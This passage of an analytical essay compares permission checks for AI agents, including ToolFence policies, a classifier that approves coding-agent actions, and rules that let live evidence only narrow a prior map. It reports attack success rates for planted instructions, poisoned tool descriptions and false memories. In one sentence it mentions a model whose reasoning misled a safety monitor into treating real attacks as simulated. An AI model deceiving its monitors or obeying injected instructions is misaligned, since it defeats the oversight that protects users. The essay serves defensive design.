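*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use a permitted tool but change an important value. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named on a bill. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a language model turns the request into rules that allow one payment of $100 and require the recipient's name to come from that bill. If an attacker uses another document to tell the agent to pay Mallory instead, the tool and the amount match but the source of the name doesn't, so the software blocks the payment. If the task needs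 an action that the rules left out, a separate model can review it and add a rule.

These are ToolFence's results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Attack method (benchmark) | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| Altered tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| Planted instructions and false memories (ASB) | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
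| Misleading text spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

The reviewing model is still seriously vulnerable to the AgentLAB attacks, which make harmful actions look like necessary parts of the task. It sometimes approves these actions.

### Approval by a classifier

A system can also decide on each action as it comes up, without writing a policy for the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how the company does this in its coding agent. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. For most other actions, a language model acts as a classifier and decides whether to allow or block them. Its first pass is fast and leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one blocked.

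The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. The agent therefore can't influence it with a bad argument, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. This seems wise, given that Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors into treating real attacks as simulated.

| Actions tested | Number | Errors after both passes |
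|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |

With only 52 cases, the 17% figure is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

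Anthropic argued that auto mode should replace running without checks, not careful human review. Its later data suggest that careful review is rare. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to consider some decisions more carefully.

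A high approval rate could just mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The testers also blocked a smaller share as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

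This is fairly strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them closely. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The commands were also all clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is ambiguous consent.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of exactly that weakness. It used 128 versions of tasks such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job, and varied how specific the instructions were. Of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, 115 went ahead (81%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (20%). More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds through without a check. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human verification, and people could reasonably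 disagree about what a vague request permits. Even so, the result suggests that Anthropic's 17% may be much too low for vague instructions.

The classifier also depends on the request expressing what the user wants. In *Ajar* (2026), researchers put instructions to make particular tool calls in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call they presented. That is often the right behaviour, but a user can be tricked into pasting a malicious prompt, as the Anthropic employee was in the company's security exercise. Anthropic has since described "hard denies", which are actions such as sending secrets outside that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks.

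These error rates now affect many more people. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with a few exceptions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Do live permissions remove mismatch?

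Live permissions remove one cause of mismatch, the delay between making a map and using it, but they don't remove errors about what is there now or what the user meant. The comparison below applies both approaches to examples from earlier sections. The outcomes are predictions based on the designs, not test results.

| Situation | Permission stored in advance | Permission worked out live |
|---|---|---|
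| A crew closes a lane with cones | Still allows the lane | Refuses it if the network recognises the closure |
| A lane is only for buses | Refuses it | May allow it, because the network draws it as an ordinary lane |
| The refund agent swaps two digits in the order number | Allows the refund | Refuses it if the check compares the number with the customer's message |
| The refund tool starts reading cents as dollars | Allows the refund | Also allows it, because the request and the tool's description look correct |
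| A prompt wrongly says that the internet is simulated | A firewall with a fixed allowlist still blocks unlisted addresses | May allow the attack if the check believes the prompt |

Live checks have an advantage in the swapped-digits example because they can read the customer's complaint. But in the last example, the live check and the agent are both wrong because they rely on the same false description.

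ToolFence had a similar problem. It let through five of 285 unauthorised actions, all from one AgentDojo task. The user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so the payment satisfied the rules. Checking where a value came from can't prevent an attack when the user has been deceived into supplying it.

Live permissions are also harder to review beforehand. An authority can inspect a list of approved streets before the first car drives on them, but it can't inspect a map that a network hasn't drawn yet. It can only test the network on a sample of roads and estimate how often it will be wrong. The golf cart's scores show that such a test may reveal little about other places.

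Task policies fall somewhere in between. Conseca's policies come with written reasons, and a developer can let the user approve each policy before the agent starts. Tsai and Bagdasarian still call them "less auditable" than policies written by experts. A company might have to check thousands of generated policies instead of one fixed policy. Auto mode doesn't write a policy, so a reviewer can read the classifier's instructions but can't get a complete list of what it will allow.

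### Letting live evidence only narrow the map

A cautious way to combine the two is to let live evidence remove permissions from the prior map but never add any. If the map permits the set of actions P and the live check permits the set L, the system may take only the actions in both sets, P ∩ L. It then wrongly allows an action only if both the map and the live check wrongly allow it, but it wrongly refuses an action if either one does.

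The hospital robot's map permits corridors 1 to 7, while the acceptable ones are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. In this example, its camera detects the beds in corridor 6 and the finished work in corridor 8, but it misses the water in corridor 3, mistakes a reflection in corridor 7 for an obstacle, and treats the unfinished corridor 9 as open. L is then {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9}. The last two columns use the same invented penalties as before, 10 for one kind of error and 1 for the other.

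| Rule | Wrong permissions | Wrong refusals | Cost if wrong permissions are worse | Cost if wrong refusals are worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 3, 6 | 8 | 21 | 12 |
| Camera only | 3, 9 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Both must agree | 3 | 7, 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Either is enough | 3, 6, 9 | none | 30 | 3 |

The cautious rule is the best of the four if wrongly permitting an action is worse than wrongly refusing one, and the worst if the reverse is true. It also requires the live check to be fairly independent of the map. A network that uses the old map as a hint may repeat the map's errors, so its agreement with the map is weaker evidence than it appears.

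Li and colleagues measured the cost of this rule for software agents. In one experiment with attacks on the model Llama 3.3-70B, they removed ToolFence's ability to add rules during a task:

| Version | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| ToolFence without later widening | 4.8% | 35.8% |

Forbidding later widening of the permissions prevented hardly any more attacks, and the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence, evidently because the original rules left out many legitimate steps. This comparison favours allowing widening after review, but only against the attacks in that benchmark. On AgentLAB's longer attacks, the model that reviewed the changes was one of the weak points.

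*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a similar drawback with a strict allowlist for banking tasks. Ordinary task completion fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. One blocked payment could cause a 20-point drop only if the test had very few different tasks, so the result is not a good estimate for banking in general. Both of the 2026 models in the test resisted every attack without the allowlist, so for them it caused wrong refusals without preventing any successful attacks.

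As a compromise, Progent narrows permissions automatically and asks for approval before widening them. On AgentDojo, only 6% of its policy updates needed approval. If people approve those updates as readily as Claude Code's users approve prompts, this rule will offer little protection. But people may pay more attention to a few important questions than to dozens of routine ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans supports this idea somewhat, although nobody has shown that it holds for Progent.

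In driving, Autoware already follows a similar rule, computing paths only inside the mapped area and stopping for obstacles. The rule's drawback is clearest at roadworks where a crew directs traffic onto the wrong side of the road. That lane is off-limits on the map, so a car that can only narrow its permissions has to stop, even if it interprets the diversion correctly. It can continue only with a temporary map change or permission from someone authorized to give it. A car that could widen its own permissions would get through without help, but it could also drive into oncoming traffic if it misread the cones.
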